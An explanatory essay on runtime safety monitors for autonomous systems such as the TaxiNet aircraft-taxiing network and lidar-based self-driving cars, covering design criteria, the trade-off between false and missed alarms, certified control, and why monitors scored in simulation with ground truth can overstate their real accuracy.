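# Runtime monitors for autonomous systems: what they should satisfy, and why simulation can overstate how well they work

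## What a runtime monitor does and how simulation is used to build one

A runtime monitor observes an autonomous system in operation and raises an alarm when the system violates a safety requirement or is about to. Engineers build monitors for self-driving cars, drones, factory robots and aircraft. Unlike testing, which covers a sample of situations before the system enters service, a monitor runs whenever the system is operating and deals with whatever situation it is in. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) lists "safety kernels", "safety managers" and "emergency layers" among the other names for monitors.

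Some monitors are simple. In one of the survey's examples, a factory robot must not collide with people, so a laser measures the distance to any obstacle and the monitor compares it with the robot's braking distance. Other monitors have more to estimate. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) describes an autonomous plane approaching a runway with ground traffic on it. The plane's cameras give only rough positions for the vehicles, and no sensor measures where they will go next. The monitor has to estimate the risk, which is the probability that the plane will come too close to a vehicle during the landing, and raise an alarm when the risk exceeds a threshold. Its only input is a trace, the sequence of observations it has received so far. Formally, a monitor of this kind is a function that assigns each trace a number between 0 and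 1.

### Why learned components need a monitor

Regulators approve conventional flight software largely on evidence that developers gather in advance. Under DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, developers must show that a program implements its requirements and does nothing else (Cofer, 2020, *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*). They derive tests from the requirements and measure which parts of the code those tests exercise. They must account for any code the tests don't reach, because it could contain an unintended function.

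This procedure does not work for a neural network. The network's behaviour comes from numerical weights set by training, and no engineer chose any of them to meet a particular requirement. Cofer argues that because nothing in such a component traces back to a design intention, measuring code coverage cannot rule out unexpected behaviour. Ferreira and colleagues describe further difficulties. Because a network learns from examples, there is often no well-defined specification to test it against. The range of possible camera images is too large to validate in full. Networks also assign high confidence to wrong answers, so their confidence scores are a poor warning sign.

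The requirement on the system as a whole is usually easy to formalize. "Stay within so many metres of the line" takes one formula. But developers do not fully know the conditions under which a learned component will keep the system within that requirement, as Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021) observe in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*. Their example is a module that reads speed signs. Its developers can measure its accuracy on labelled photographs, but its accuracy on the road may also depend on the weather or the speed of the car, and they cannot learn about that from the photographs alone. Sometimes the requirement itself is also hard to formalize. Goodloe notes in *Challenges in High-Assurance Runtime Verification* that "do not behave erratically" seems reasonable to any adult, but expressing it in logic is an open-ended problem.

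According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a monitor is useful because it lets engineers focus their formal reasoning on the conditions for safe operation rather than on the network, which is much larger. The monitor does not verify the learned component itself.

### The Simplex arrangement

An alarm helps only if something acts on it. The usual arrangement, called Simplex, has two controllers. The advanced controller does the normal work and may contain learned components that nobody can fully verify. The fallback controller is simpler and less capable, but engineers can assure it by conventional means. The monitor is part of a decision module that selects which controller runs the system. When the monitor raises an alarm, the module switches to the fallback, and it can switch back once conditions are safe again.

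*SOTER on ROS* (Shivakumar, Torfah and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple simulated example. A drone visits a series of points in a walled square, and its route planner has no information about the walls. Before each step, the decision module checks whether any of the next few waypoints is too close to a wall. If one is, the fallback controller takes over and flies the drone back to the middle. The number of waypoints checked is adjustable, and checking two instead of one keeps the drone further from the walls, which is safer but leaves more of the space unused.

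The safety argument for Simplex is that defects in the advanced controller endanger no one if the monitor always switches in time and the fallback always reaches a safe state. The argument depends entirely on those two conditions, and Cofer himself questions whether engineers can define a monitor and a fallback that are simpler to verify than the learned component. The answer varies with the task. An aircraft rolling slowly along the ground can simply stop, but an aircraft a few metres above the runway has no such easy fallback.

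### The TaxiNet task

Taxiing is also the task used in much of the research. TaxiNet is a neural network that Boeing developed for Assured Autonomy, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) describes the set-up. The network estimates the aircraft's cross-track error and heading error from each image taken by a forward-facing camera on the right wing. The cross-track error is the aircraft's distance to the left or right of the runway centreline, and the heading error is the angle between the aircraft's nose and the centreline. A short handwritten controller turns the two estimates into a steering angle. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 m of the centreline.

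The controller can be as plain as the one in *SAVER* (2024), where a Cessna 208B taxis at 5 metres per second:

φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

Here p is the estimated cross-track error in metres, θ is the estimated heading error in degrees and φ is the steering angle. If an aircraft is 5 m off the line and pointing 10 degrees further away from it, the controller commands −8.1 degrees, back towards the line. If the network's estimate of p is consistently wrong by 2 m, the controller steers until the estimate is zero, and the aircraft then rolls along 2 m to one side of the centreline, outside Boeing's limit. A monitor that compared the estimate with the limit would raise no alarm.

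Large errors of this kind did occur. Fremont and colleagues ran more than 4,000 simulated taxi runs of 30 seconds each, in varied light and weather, with the aircraft starting up to 8 m off the line. The aircraft only had to come within 1.5 m of the line inside ten seconds and stay there. It did so in 55.2% of runs, and in 9.1% it left the runway. One cause of failure was the aircraft's own shadow, which enters the picture shortly after noon in clear weather. Another was a crossing runway that interrupts the painted markings. Retraining raised the success rate to 86%. Fremont and colleagues still considered this clearly insufficient for a safety-critical system, and noted that TaxiNet was a simple prototype never intended for deployment.

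A monitor for TaxiNet has to predict, from data other than the network's own output, whether the aircraft will stray too far from the centreline if TaxiNet stays in control. Torfah and colleagues used simulated runs to learn monitors that issue alerts based on conditions such as the time of day, the weather and skid marks on the runway. Cofer's team at the avionics company Collins Aerospace instead built monitors that estimate the cross-track error independently of TaxiNet, using satellite positioning, conventional line detection in camera images, or inertial sensors. In that design, a contingency manager then commands the aircraft to continue at normal speed, slow down or halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the estimates time to improve, which avoids some unnecessary stops.

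Boeing (2025) reports that ground operations, including taxiing, account for more than 10% of commercial airplane fatalities, and that it has tested automated taxiing on a real Cessna, with pilots on board, at a NASA site in California. In *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety*, Warwick describes tests that were part of a project with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to work out what regulators should require of such systems. Those requirements are still unsettled. EASA published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025 and had yet to respond to the public comments in September 2026, according to Ryan (2026) in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

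### Alarms, horizons and operating conditions

A monitor for TaxiNet can make two kinds of error. A false alarm occurs when the monitor raises an alarm but the aircraft would have stayed within the limit anyway. On a clear afternoon, for example, a false alarm could cause the fallback to halt the aircraft on an active runway. A missed alarm occurs when the monitor raises no alarm before a real violation. For example, a shadow moving across the image could make the estimate drift until the aircraft rolls off the edge with TaxiNet still steering. Lowering the risk threshold at which the monitor reacts reduces missed alarms but increases false ones.

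The prediction horizon is how far ahead the monitor has to predict a violation. Torfah and colleagues tie it to the time that the contingency plan needs. For example, an aircraft moving at 5 metres per second and pointing 10 degrees off the centreline drifts sideways at almost 0.9 metres per second. Suppose the contingency plan is to brake evenly to a stop in three seconds without correcting the heading. The aircraft rolls another 7.5 metres, of which 1.3 metres is sideways. To stop inside Boeing's limit of 1.5 metres, it must start braking when it is only 0.2 metres from the centreline, where its position still looks safe. Without braking, it would cross the limit about one and a half seconds later, so the horizon must be at least that long, plus the time the monitor needs to compute its answer. The interval between an alarm and the failure it warns of is called the lead time. Monitors for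 cars also have a prediction horizon. *EvoEye* (2026), for example, defines its task as predicting, from signals inside the driving software, whether the car will collide within the next H seconds.

The remaining term is the operational design domain, the conditions under which a system or component is meant to work safely. An EASA concept paper on machine learning applies the term to the learned component and includes restrictions on environment, geography and time of day. For TaxiNet, the domain might be daylight, little rain and a runway without crossings. EASA's definition also allows the permitted range of one condition to depend on another, as it would have to for TaxiNet. Fremont and colleagues found that at eight in the morning TaxiNet did much worse under dark cloud than under a clear sky, but at two in the afternoon, when the shadow was a factor, it did worse under a clear sky.

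Checking whether the aircraft is inside this domain is one of three forms of monitoring that Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) distinguish in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*. It differs from predicting a violation, because the network can fail in conditions that its designers listed as acceptable and cope in conditions they excluded. Defining the domain is also hard. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) proposes a method on the grounds that EASA asks developers to define the domain without giving further guidance on how to do it.

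### Why developers turn to simulators

To learn when TaxiNet fails, a developer needs many examples of it failing. On a real runway, each example puts an aircraft and its crew at risk, and a mature system fails so rarely that collecting enough cases could take years. False alarms are also hard to identify there, because once the fallback has stopped the aircraft, nobody can observe what TaxiNet would have done. In a simulator, the developer can rerun the same situation with the monitor switched off.

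In the procedure Torfah and colleagues describe for building a monitor, the developer first writes a description of the situations to cover. For TaxiNet, the description specifies any time between 6 am and 6 pm, rain in a third of cases, and a starting point up to 8 m off the line and up to 2,000 m down the runway. A program draws situations at random from this description and runs each one in X-Plane, a flight simulator that renders the camera images and computes the aircraft's motion. The developer then removes from the recordings everything a real aircraft could not reliably measure, and cuts the rest into short segments so that the monitor does not depend on how a run began. Each segment gets a label, safe or unsafe, based on what happened to the aircraft over the following steps of the run. Finally, a learning algorithm searches for a rule that reproduces the labels from the segments.

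The simulator is hard to replace as a source of labels. X-Plane has the aircraft's exact position at every step, so we can check directly whether the aircraft broke the limit. The actual state of the system and its surroundings is called the ground truth. Fremont and colleagues also used it to diagnose failures. They repeated the failed runs with the true position fed to the steering controller in place of the network's estimate. Every run then succeeded, so they attributed the failures to the network alone. On a real runway, the exact position is not available, and the instruments in Cofer's design all produce estimates, each with its own error.

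A simulator contains observable data, which are the measurements and signals that the real system can supply to the monitor during operation. It also contains privileged data, which exist only in the simulator, such as the exact offset from the centreline. Developers can legitimately use privileged data to label segments, because labelling happens before deployment, but a monitor that takes privileged data as an input cannot run on the aircraft. A less obvious problem arises when an input exists on the real machine but is far cleaner in simulation.

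Developers therefore build and score monitors in a simulator, where the true state of the world is available at every step, but hope to use them on machines that must infer their state from their sensors. A monitor's score in the simulator may not predict how well it performs on such a machine.

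## The criteria a monitor should meet, and why they conflict

Besides scoring well in a simulator, a monitor must run on the real machine, raise its alarms early enough for the system to act on them, and be simple enough to check. Torfah and colleagues turn these demands into three criteria: implementability, quantitative correctness and trustworthiness. They present the criteria as a wish list, not strict requirements, and add that, to the best of their knowledge, "no current formalism or method achieves them fully". This is partly because improving a monitor on one criterion often makes another harder to meet.

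### Implementability, correctness and trustworthiness

Implementability means that the monitor can run on the target system during operation. Its inputs must therefore be data the system can observe, which rules out ground truth. Torfah and colleagues also want the inputs to be reliable. They suggest that a monitor for TaxiNet should use neither the camera images nor the network's output, even though the aircraft's camera is always available. A shadow that misleads the network could also mislead a monitor that uses the same image.

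The alarm must come soon enough for the system to take corrective action. In the braking example above, a monitor would raise the alarm too late if it received the decisive data 1.5 seconds before the aircraft crossed the limit but needed two seconds to compute its answer.

The monitor must also fit in the onboard computer's memory. Torfah and colleagues warn against huge lookup tables and complex numerical or iterative calculations. To save memory, their monitor uses a short, recent segment of the trace instead of the whole history. Developers can also cap the size of the learned rule, for instance the depth of a decision tree, which produces its output through a series of yes-or-no tests. Torfah and colleagues' toolkit, VerifAI, produces executable monitors but does not compile them for a real system's computer, so their TaxiNet results do not test this criterion.

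Quantitative correctness concerns how often the monitor errs. Torfah and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect the right verdict on every trace, because developers would have to search through everything the system and its surroundings could do together. The observable data also limit how accurate any monitor can be. Correctness is therefore a matter of degree. Developers can improve it by running more simulations, so that the training data contain more rare cases, by giving the monitor more kinds of input, so that it can distinguish situations that looked the same before, or by using a richer type of rule than a simple decision tree.

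Torfah and colleagues require the monitor to be more trustworthy than the system it watches, because it has to make up for that system's weaknesses. If the monitor were a second neural network as opaque as TaxiNet, an engineer would have the same reasons to doubt both. A monitor learned from simulations is supported only by statistical evidence, so people or verification tools must be able to inspect it and trace how it produces its outputs. Developers can also simulate the system with the monitor in place and search for situations where the monitor fails.

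### What other lists add

Torfah and colleagues compare their criteria with the general criteria for runtime monitors that Sánchez, Schneider and colleagues (2018) describe in *A Survey of Challenges for Runtime Verification from Advanced Application Domains*. The survey collects challenges from fields as different as computer hardware, data protection and legal contracts. Much of its material on machines with sensors agrees with the criterion of implementability. Sánchez and colleagues point out that engineers usually write specifications as if time were continuous and every variable were observable with infinite precision. A real monitor receives noisy samples at intervals, and some variables have no sensor to measure them. The monitor often runs on a small embedded computer with limited bandwidth, memory and time.

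The survey also includes a requirement, omitted by Torfah and colleagues, that the monitor should not disturb the system. Measuring code inserted into a program slows the program down and can upset its timing. Removing the code can also cause trouble, because the tasks then use the processor's cache differently and may no longer fit their schedule. Hardware probes avoid this interference but give access to less information about what the program is doing. Schirmer's (2025) thesis on monitors for drones, *Specifying Monitors for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, describes a similar choice about where to run the monitor. On the drone's own computer, the monitor has direct access to internal data. If the monitor runs on a separate computer, a crash of one computer cannot bring down the other, but the monitor receives less data and is harder to synchronize.

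The two lists differ most on correctness. Sánchez and colleagues define their field as checking traces against formal specifications, so an engineer has already written down what the monitor should look for. Torfah and colleagues start from the problem that nobody fully knows the conditions under which a learned component is safe, so their monitor's rule is an estimate and needs an error rate.

Neither list helps an engineer decide what to monitor. In *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023) object that engineers often rely on their own judgement or monitor whatever information happens to be available. Their method starts instead from the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate. For each claim in the argument, engineers ask what could happen in operation that would undermine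 it, then decide how to detect such an event and at what point to react. The table gives some of the results for a self-driving car's object detection system.

| Claim in the safety case | What to monitor | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection meets its safety requirement | Pedestrians missed across the whole fleet | Misses per 1,000 miles exceed the rate in testing by 10% |
| The test cases cover the operating conditions | Light levels, surfaces and colours in camera images | Images fall outside the range of the test data |
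| The test platform represents the real car | Changes to sensors, processors and other parts | Notice of a modification |
| A sound process produced the software | Software version | A version without approval is running |

The 10% trigger in this example is still within the safety requirement, because the car did much better in testing than it had to. It therefore provides a warning that the safety case is weakening before the car becomes unsafe. Somebody then has to assess the warning and, depending on what they find, may show that another subsystem makes up for the shortfall, restrict where or how fast the cars drive, or ground the fleet. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy want a named organisation to be responsible for this, and note that the information may have to come from fleet owners, garages, manufacturers and private owners.

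The method gives a reason for each monitor but does not ensure that the monitor can be built. A car that fails to detect a pedestrian has no record of the failure, so counting misses requires another source, such as a second sensor or a later review of recordings. Most of the triggers concern changes over weeks or months, so they could not warn of a collision seconds ahead. The example is an illustration, and Hawkins and Ryan Conmy had not yet evaluated the method on systems in operation.

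A more recent list covers both the technical details and the response. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other machines that act on learned decisions, recommends that developers specify five things for every condition they monitor. The entries for TaxiNet below are invented examples:

- **The assumption:** TaxiNet's estimate of the cross-track error is accurate to half a metre.
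- **The signal and its update rate:** a satellite-based estimate of the same error, ten times a second.
- **The threshold:** the two estimates differ by more than half a metre.
- **The response and its deadline:** the aircraft starts braking within a fifth of a second.
- **The responsible authority:** the pilot decides whether taxiing may resume.

The deadline matters because detecting a problem does not help once it is too late to intervene safely. The survey also recommends specifying what happens when the monitor itself fails, for example because its data are out of date, its threshold is wrong or it raises more alerts than anyone can handle. But the five entries do not limit how often the monitor may be wrong, so a developer could fill in all of them for a monitor that raises frequent false alarms.

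### Missed alarms and false alarms

When verification researchers cannot make a monitor fully correct, they often design it to raise an alarm whenever a violation is possible. Such a monitor may give false alarms, but it never misses a violation. Torfah and colleagues advise against this approach for autonomous systems because the monitors raise so many alarms that people typically ignore them.

The monitor raises so many alarms because it cannot distinguish many dangerous situations from harmless ones. Suppose that the monitor receives identical inputs for 100 segments in the training data, and that the aircraft strayed from the centreline after only one of them. The monitor has to produce the same output for all 100. If it must never miss a violation, it has to raise an alarm every time, and 99 of the alarms will be false. The same applies to every other combination of inputs that has ever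 preceded a violation. Torfah and colleagues describe a way of preparing training data that leads to this result, in which the developer labels all copies of a segment "unsafe" if any copy has that label.

Even a much less cautious monitor can produce mostly false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose a system fails on one trip in 1,000, and the monitor raises an alarm before every failure and on 2% of the safe trips. Over 1,000 trips it will raise about 21 alarms, 20 of them false. An operator who has checked 20 false alarms has good reason to expect the next one to be false too. If the fallback controller reacts automatically, nobody can ignore the alarm, but the machine makes 20 needless stops, which can themselves be dangerous. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* gives the example of a robot that has to stop while balancing or carrying a load.

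Torfah and colleagues recommend accepting both kinds of error but treating missed alarms as more serious. For TaxiNet, they adjusted the weights in the learning algorithm to reflect this. The resulting monitors raised more false alarms but misjudged fewer of the situations in which the aircraft left the runway. The right balance depends on the consequences of each error, which depend on the fallback. A false alarm that slows an aircraft for a few seconds is much less disruptive than one that blocks a runway.

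Rozier (2017) is much less willing to accept false alarms. *On the Evaluation and Comparison of Runtime Verification Tools* proposes rules for a competition between monitoring tools for aircraft and similar systems, and applies the medical principle "first, do no harm". A missing verdict may allow a fault to occur, but a wrong verdict can cause a working system to fail. Under the proposed rules, a tool earns some credit for returning "I don't know", whereas a single wrong answer can disqualify it.

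The two positions mostly concern different tasks, so they conflict less than they appear to. Rozier's competition is about checking whether recorded values satisfy a formula, which has a correct answer once all the values are available. Torfah and colleagues want a warning before the violation occurs, when nobody can know the answer yet. Rozier accepts that such warnings must rest on estimated probabilities and describes this as trading time for correctness.

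The same trade-off affects simple rules. In one of Schirmer's examples, an aircraft told to climb must gain altitude over three consecutive readings within one second. The monitor can confirm success as soon as it has three rising readings, but it cannot confirm a violation until the full second has passed. Raising the alarm after half a second would give a longer lead time, but would also flag some aircraft that were just slow to respond.

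### More inputs, more to inspect

Torfah and colleagues used 500 simulated runs to learn two monitors for TaxiNet, one with an extra input. The simpler monitor received only conditions that stay the same throughout a run, namely the weather, the time of day and the aircraft's initial position and heading. It raised alarms mainly between noon and 6 pm in clear weather, when the aircraft's shadow confuses the network. Even with this monitor, the aircraft left the runway in many runs, often near the markers at 1,000 feet, where a long stretch of black skid marks covers the centreline.

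The other monitor also received information about skid marks over the last ten time steps. After ten steps on a marked stretch, it raised an alarm, and a stand-in for a human pilot steered the aircraft back to the centre. TaxiNet took over again at the end of the stretch. Torfah and colleagues illustrate the improvement with example runs but give no error rates. The monitor improved because the extra input let it distinguish a runway with skid marks from one without them.

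The extra input makes the monitor harder to inspect. Just 16 times of day, six types of cloud, four levels of rain and eight starting positions make 3,072 combinations. Ten yes-or-no readings for skid marks raise the number of possible segments to more than three million. A decision tree groups most of these together, but an engineer who wants to know when the monitor will fail to raise an alarm still has far more to consider. Torfah and colleagues acknowledge that this makes accuracy and explainability conflict to some extent. They suggest comparing monitors that are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no alternative is better on one of the two counts without being worse on the other.

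Each new input must also be available outside the simulator. A real aircraft could look up skid marks on a map of the runway or detect them with a camera. But the map would go out of date as landing aircraft left new marks, and Torfah and colleagues would rather avoid using camera images as input.

More powerful rules can conflict with limits on memory. Schirmer's thesis uses RTLola, a language for describing monitors that calculate with streams of sensor values. To average the altitude over the last second, a monitor can divide the second into short slices, keep a sum and a count for each slice, and discard the readings. To find the median, it needs every reading, so its memory use grows with the number of readings. Schirmer therefore advises that monitors running in flight use only calculations that can combine results from separate slices in this way. An engineer might still prefer the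 median, because a single wild reading hardly affects it. According to Schirmer, no current specification language can express every type of property that engineers want to monitor, and some languages restrict what engineers can write in order to guarantee a limit on memory.

A formal specification usually makes a monitor easier to read. Schirmer's rule about climbing takes three lines in RTLola, while an equivalent handwritten program takes about 40 and has to manage its own timer and stored values. But engineers still need to check the specification and the tools that process it. When Schirmer and colleagues ran an automatic checker on existing specifications for aircraft monitors, they found previously unknown critical bugs. Rozier describes a test in which each of eleven programs for solving a closely related logic problem gave at least one wrong answer.

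### The "choose two" argument

Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) go further in *Certified Control*. They name three properties that a monitor for a self-driving car should have, and argue that a monitor of the conventional kind can have two of them but not all three:

- A **verifiable** monitor is small and simple enough for formal verification or exhaustive testing.
- A **tolerant** monitor intervenes only when the action proposed by the main controller would be a safety risk.
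- A **sensitive** monitor keeps the car safe in a wide range of typical conditions. If it could have prevented a collision, it is not enough for it to make the collision less severe.

A monitor is tolerant if it raises few false alarms and sensitive if it has few missed alarms. Verifiability is a strict form of trustworthiness, and it takes a lot of work to achieve. Jackson and colleagues cite an operating system core of about 10,000 lines, whose verification took 200,000 lines of handwritten proof and 25 to 30 person-years. They also doubt that anyone can verify the large neural networks that self-driving cars use to interpret camera images.

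The main example is a car driving through snow. The car detects obstacles with lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. In falling snow, many of the measured points are snowflakes just ahead of the car. A simple monitor could brake whenever more than a certain share of the points is closer than the car's stopping distance. If engineers set this share high enough for the car to drive through snow, the monitor may miss a motorcycle, which can account for less than 10% of the points. If they set it low enough to detect the motorcycle, the car will brake for snow on an empty road. Avoiding both errors requires an algorithm that distinguishes snowflakes from obstacles, which makes the monitor much harder to verify.

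Existing systems also lack one property or another. Automatic emergency braking uses radar to detect when a car in front is dangerously close. It may brake too late to prevent a collision, so it is not sensitive. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal rules for how cars should behave towards other road users, relies on the car's full perception system to locate them. It can be tolerant and sensitive, but the perception system is too complex to verify. A monitor that never allowed the car to move would be verifiable and sensitive, but too intolerant to be useful.

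Jackson and colleagues support their claim with examples but do not prove it. It is convincing where harmless and dangerous things look alike to a simple sensor, as in snow, but weaker where one measurement is enough to detect danger. The factory robot described earlier stops when its laser detects anything within its braking distance. If the robot's path is normally clear, this monitor can be simple, miss very little and cause few needless stops. For TaxiNet, satellite positioning estimates the cross-track error without interpreting any images. The argument therefore applies mainly to monitors that must recognize what is around them.

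### Certified control

Jackson and colleagues propose to keep the monitor simple by leaving the recognition to the main controller. The monitor then only checks the evidence that the controller supplies, which is much easier than finding it. For a car with lidar, the procedure has five steps:

1. The lidar unit measures the points ahead and gives them a digital signature, so that no other component can alter or invent a point undetected.
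2. The main controller interprets the scene with software of any complexity. In snow, it treats points with unusually few neighbours as snowflakes and leaves them out.
3. The controller assembles a certificate. This contains the action it proposes, such as driving on at the current speed, the signed points it has selected, and figures such as the edges of the lane and the stopping distance.
4. The monitor checks the signatures and the points. No point may be closer than the stopping distance, the points must extend across the whole lane, and the gaps between them must not exceed a fixed limit.
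5. If everything is in order, the monitor passes the action on to the steering, motor and brakes. Otherwise, it blocks the action or replaces it with a safer one.

The check works because each point is evidence of a clear line from the sensor to the surface that reflected the pulse. If these lines are close enough together, no large obstacle fits between them. Let δ be the largest gap allowed between neighbouring points in a horizontal row, with all points projected onto an upright plane at the stopping distance. The outermost points must also be within δ of the edges of the lane. Suppose an obstacle in the lane is wider than δ and its left side lies between the points x₁ and x₂. Its right side is more than δ further to the right, which puts it beyond x₂, so the obstacle blocks the line to x₂. The pulse would have bounced off the obstacle and produced a point closer than the stopping distance,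 which the monitor would have rejected.

Similar reasoning applies vertically, so a valid certificate rules out any obstacle that is both wider and taller than the permitted gaps. The controller can leave points out, but it cannot hide a large obstacle this way, because the monitor detects the gap they leave. Snowflakes are scattered, so removing them leaves only small gaps unless the snow is so thick that few pulses get through.

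Jackson and colleagues tried this out on a remote-controlled car one-tenth the size of a real one. To test tolerance, they dropped confetti-like paper in front of the car to imitate snow. With suitable settings, the controller filtered out the confetti, and the monitor accepted the certificate when there was enough space ahead. To test sensitivity, they deliberately altered the controller so that it also filtered out thin obstacles, and used plastic cables as fallen branches. The missing points left gaps that were too wide, and the monitor rejected the certificate. (The paper's account of these tests appears to swap the words "tolerance" and "sensitivity"; the usage here follows its definitions.)

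The monitor has 32 lines of code, while the part of the controller that filters the snow and produces the certificate has 2,162, almost 70 times as many. All but 98 of those 2,162 lines belong to two general-purpose software libraries. Counting the libraries is reasonable because a monitor that did its own filtering would depend on them, and engineers would have to verify them too. But the code written specifically for the task is only about three times as long as the monitor. On the other hand, a real car's perception software, with its neural networks, would be far larger than this simple snow filter.

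The monitor is short enough that Jackson and colleagues could prove by hand that its code meets the specification. They also used an automatic theorem prover to check the argument about gaps for rows of up to about 100 points. The verified code is a slightly tidied version of the program that ran on the car.

The trial shows that the design can work but does not measure its reliability. Jackson and colleagues do not report how often the monitor was right or wrong in the snow and cable tests. The car could not measure its speed accurately, so they always used the stopping distance for its top speed. They also did not build the digital signatures into the car, so nothing prevented a faulty controller from inventing points. In a separate timing test, the fastest method signed and checked 100 points in 1.4 milliseconds.

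Jackson and colleagues also designed a certificate for lane markings, which is harder because the evidence is a camera image. The controller supplies the image and the positions of the lane lines it has found. The monitor checks that the lines are parallel and the right distance apart, and uses simple image processing to check that they match markings in the image. On recordings from a real car running the driving software openpilot, the monitor caught several lane detection errors, all of which openpilot corrected within a few seconds. They had not formally verified this monitor.

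### What certified control leaves unsolved

The lidar certificate describes only the size and shape of obstacles. A paper bag can block the same points as a falling rock, so the monitor has to treat them alike and will stop the car for some harmless objects.

Thin objects can escape detection because the certificate rules out only obstacles that exceed the permitted gaps in both width and height. A tall, narrow post could therefore stand in the lane in front of a car with a valid certificate. Engineers can reduce the permitted horizontal gap, but the lidar scans at fixed vertical angles, so the gaps between its rows grow with distance. This makes a thin horizontal object, such as a bar across the road, harder to detect than a thin upright one. Jackson and colleagues regard these as limits of this particular certificate, not of the general approach. They argue that if someone has a sound method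 of detecting such objects, it should be possible to turn its reasoning into a certificate. This assumes that the controller can produce evidence for its decisions, which may not be true of a single neural network that turns sensor data directly into steering commands.

A bug in the controller can also cause a needless stop, because the monitor intervenes whenever the controller fails to produce a valid certificate, even if the road is clear. Jackson and colleagues consider it reasonable to stop a car whose software has failed, but admit that this becomes a problem when stopping is itself risky. The bug also exposes a gap in their answer to the "choose two" argument, because their proof covers sensitivity but not tolerance. It shows that, within the limits on size, the monitor will not let the car drive towards an obstacle. Whether the monitor is tolerant depends on how reliably the unverified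 controller produces certificates.

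## Theory: what a monitor can know from observable data

Observable data limit how accurate any monitor can be, and better algorithms or more training cannot remove this limit. Theoretical work shows what the limit is and how much computation a monitor needs to reach it.

### Paths, traces and risk

Skurka and colleagues describe a system using two sets of variables. System variables represent the actual state of the machine and its surroundings, and observation variables represent what the monitor receives. For the plane approaching a runway with ground traffic, the vehicles' true positions are system variables, and the positions the plane's perception software reports are observation variables. A path is the sequence of true states that produces a trace. Because sensors are noisy, the same path can produce different traces. Monitoring is difficult because different paths can also produce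 the same trace.

The safety requirement concerns the path. For a path π and a prediction horizon of h steps, the risk r(π) is the probability that the system will violate the requirement within the next h steps. A risk of 0.3 means that three in ten landings that begin with π will bring the plane too close to a vehicle within the horizon.

The monitor cannot evaluate r(π), because it does not have the path. The best it can do is to consider every path that could have produced its trace τ, and weight the risk of each path by how probable that path is given the trace:

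M*(τ) = Σ Pr(π | τ) · r(π)

The sum runs over all paths. By Bayes' rule, Pr(π | τ) is the probability of π times the probability that the sensors turn π into τ, divided by the overall probability of τ. Skurka and colleagues call M* the ideal monitor. It has the smallest mean squared error of all estimates that depend only on the trace.

The ideal monitor may need more memory or time than the real machine can provide, so Skurka and colleagues look for a cautious approximation, meaning one that never estimates less risk than the ideal monitor on any trace. A monitor that always outputs 1 is cautious but useless, so they want the one whose estimates are closest on average to the ideal ones, among the cautious monitors that meet the practical constraints.

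### Why the ideal monitor still makes mistakes

Suppose that a monitor receives one of two observations. Observation A occurs 90% of the time and carries a 2% risk of a violation. Observation B occurs 10% of the time and carries a 60% risk. Suppose also that the true state of the world settles whether a violation will follow, so that a monitor fed ground truth makes no errors. In 1,000 situations, we would expect these outcomes:

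| Observation | Situations | Violations | Safe outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 18 | 882 |
| B | 100 | 60 | 40 |

The ideal monitor outputs 0.02 after A and 0.6 after B. These probabilities are exactly right, but someone still has to decide when to raise an alarm. A monitor that never raises an alarm makes 78 errors, all missed alarms. One that raises an alarm only after B makes 58 errors, 18 missed alarms and 40 false ones. One that always raises an alarm makes 922.

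The monitor with the fewest errors therefore raises an alarm only on B. It misses 18 of the 78 violations, or 23%, and 40% of its alarms are false. No algorithm can make fewer errors with these data, because they don't distinguish the 18 dangerous cases of A from the 882 harmless ones. Improving on this requires another observation that does distinguish them. A developer who tested a monitor with ground truth as its input would measure a perfect score, even though the monitor would miss 23% of violations if it had only the observable data.

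The best threshold also depends on how bad each kind of error is. Suppose a false alarm counts as a loss of 1 and a missed alarm as a loss of 99. If the risk is p, the expected loss is 99p from staying silent and 1 − p from raising an alarm, so an alarm is worthwhile whenever p exceeds 1%. Both observations carry more risk than that, so the monitor always raises an alarm. It misses nothing, but 92% of its alarms are false, and the fallback controller is always in charge, so the advanced controller is never used.

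A cautious monitor has the same limitation, because it is defined relative to the ideal monitor and not the true state. After observation A, a cautious monitor may output 2% even in one of the 18 cases where a violation is certain. In a remark on their definition, Skurka and colleagues attribute the ideal monitor's errors to the mismatch between the system and what the monitor observes.

### What longer traces add

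Real monitors receive a series of observations, and this often helps. In *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models*, van der Maas and Junges (2025) give the example of a car that can be on a dry road, on an icy road or off the road. Its sensor recognizes a dry road but reports "icy" both for ice and for the ground beside the road. The car's movements follow a hidden Markov model, in which a system moves between states with fixed probabilities and the monitor can't observe the state directly, but receives observations that depend on it.

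The probability that the car has left the road is 10% after the readings "dry, icy" and 59% after "dry, icy, icy". Three paths could have produced the longer trace. The path that ends with the car still on the ice has a probability of 9/40, and the two paths that end off the road have a combined probability of 13/40. Dividing 13/40 by the total of 22/40 gives 13/22, or 59%.

With an alarm threshold of 25%, the monitor should raise an alarm after two icy readings in a row. Van der Maas and Junges call this monitor correct because it raises an alarm on exactly the traces whose risk exceeds the threshold. Their definition depends on risk rather than actual outcomes, so a correct monitor can still miss failures and raise false alarms. After one icy reading, it raises no alarm, although the car has already left the road in 10% of cases. After "dry, icy, icy", it raises an alarm, but the car is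 still on the road 41% of the time.

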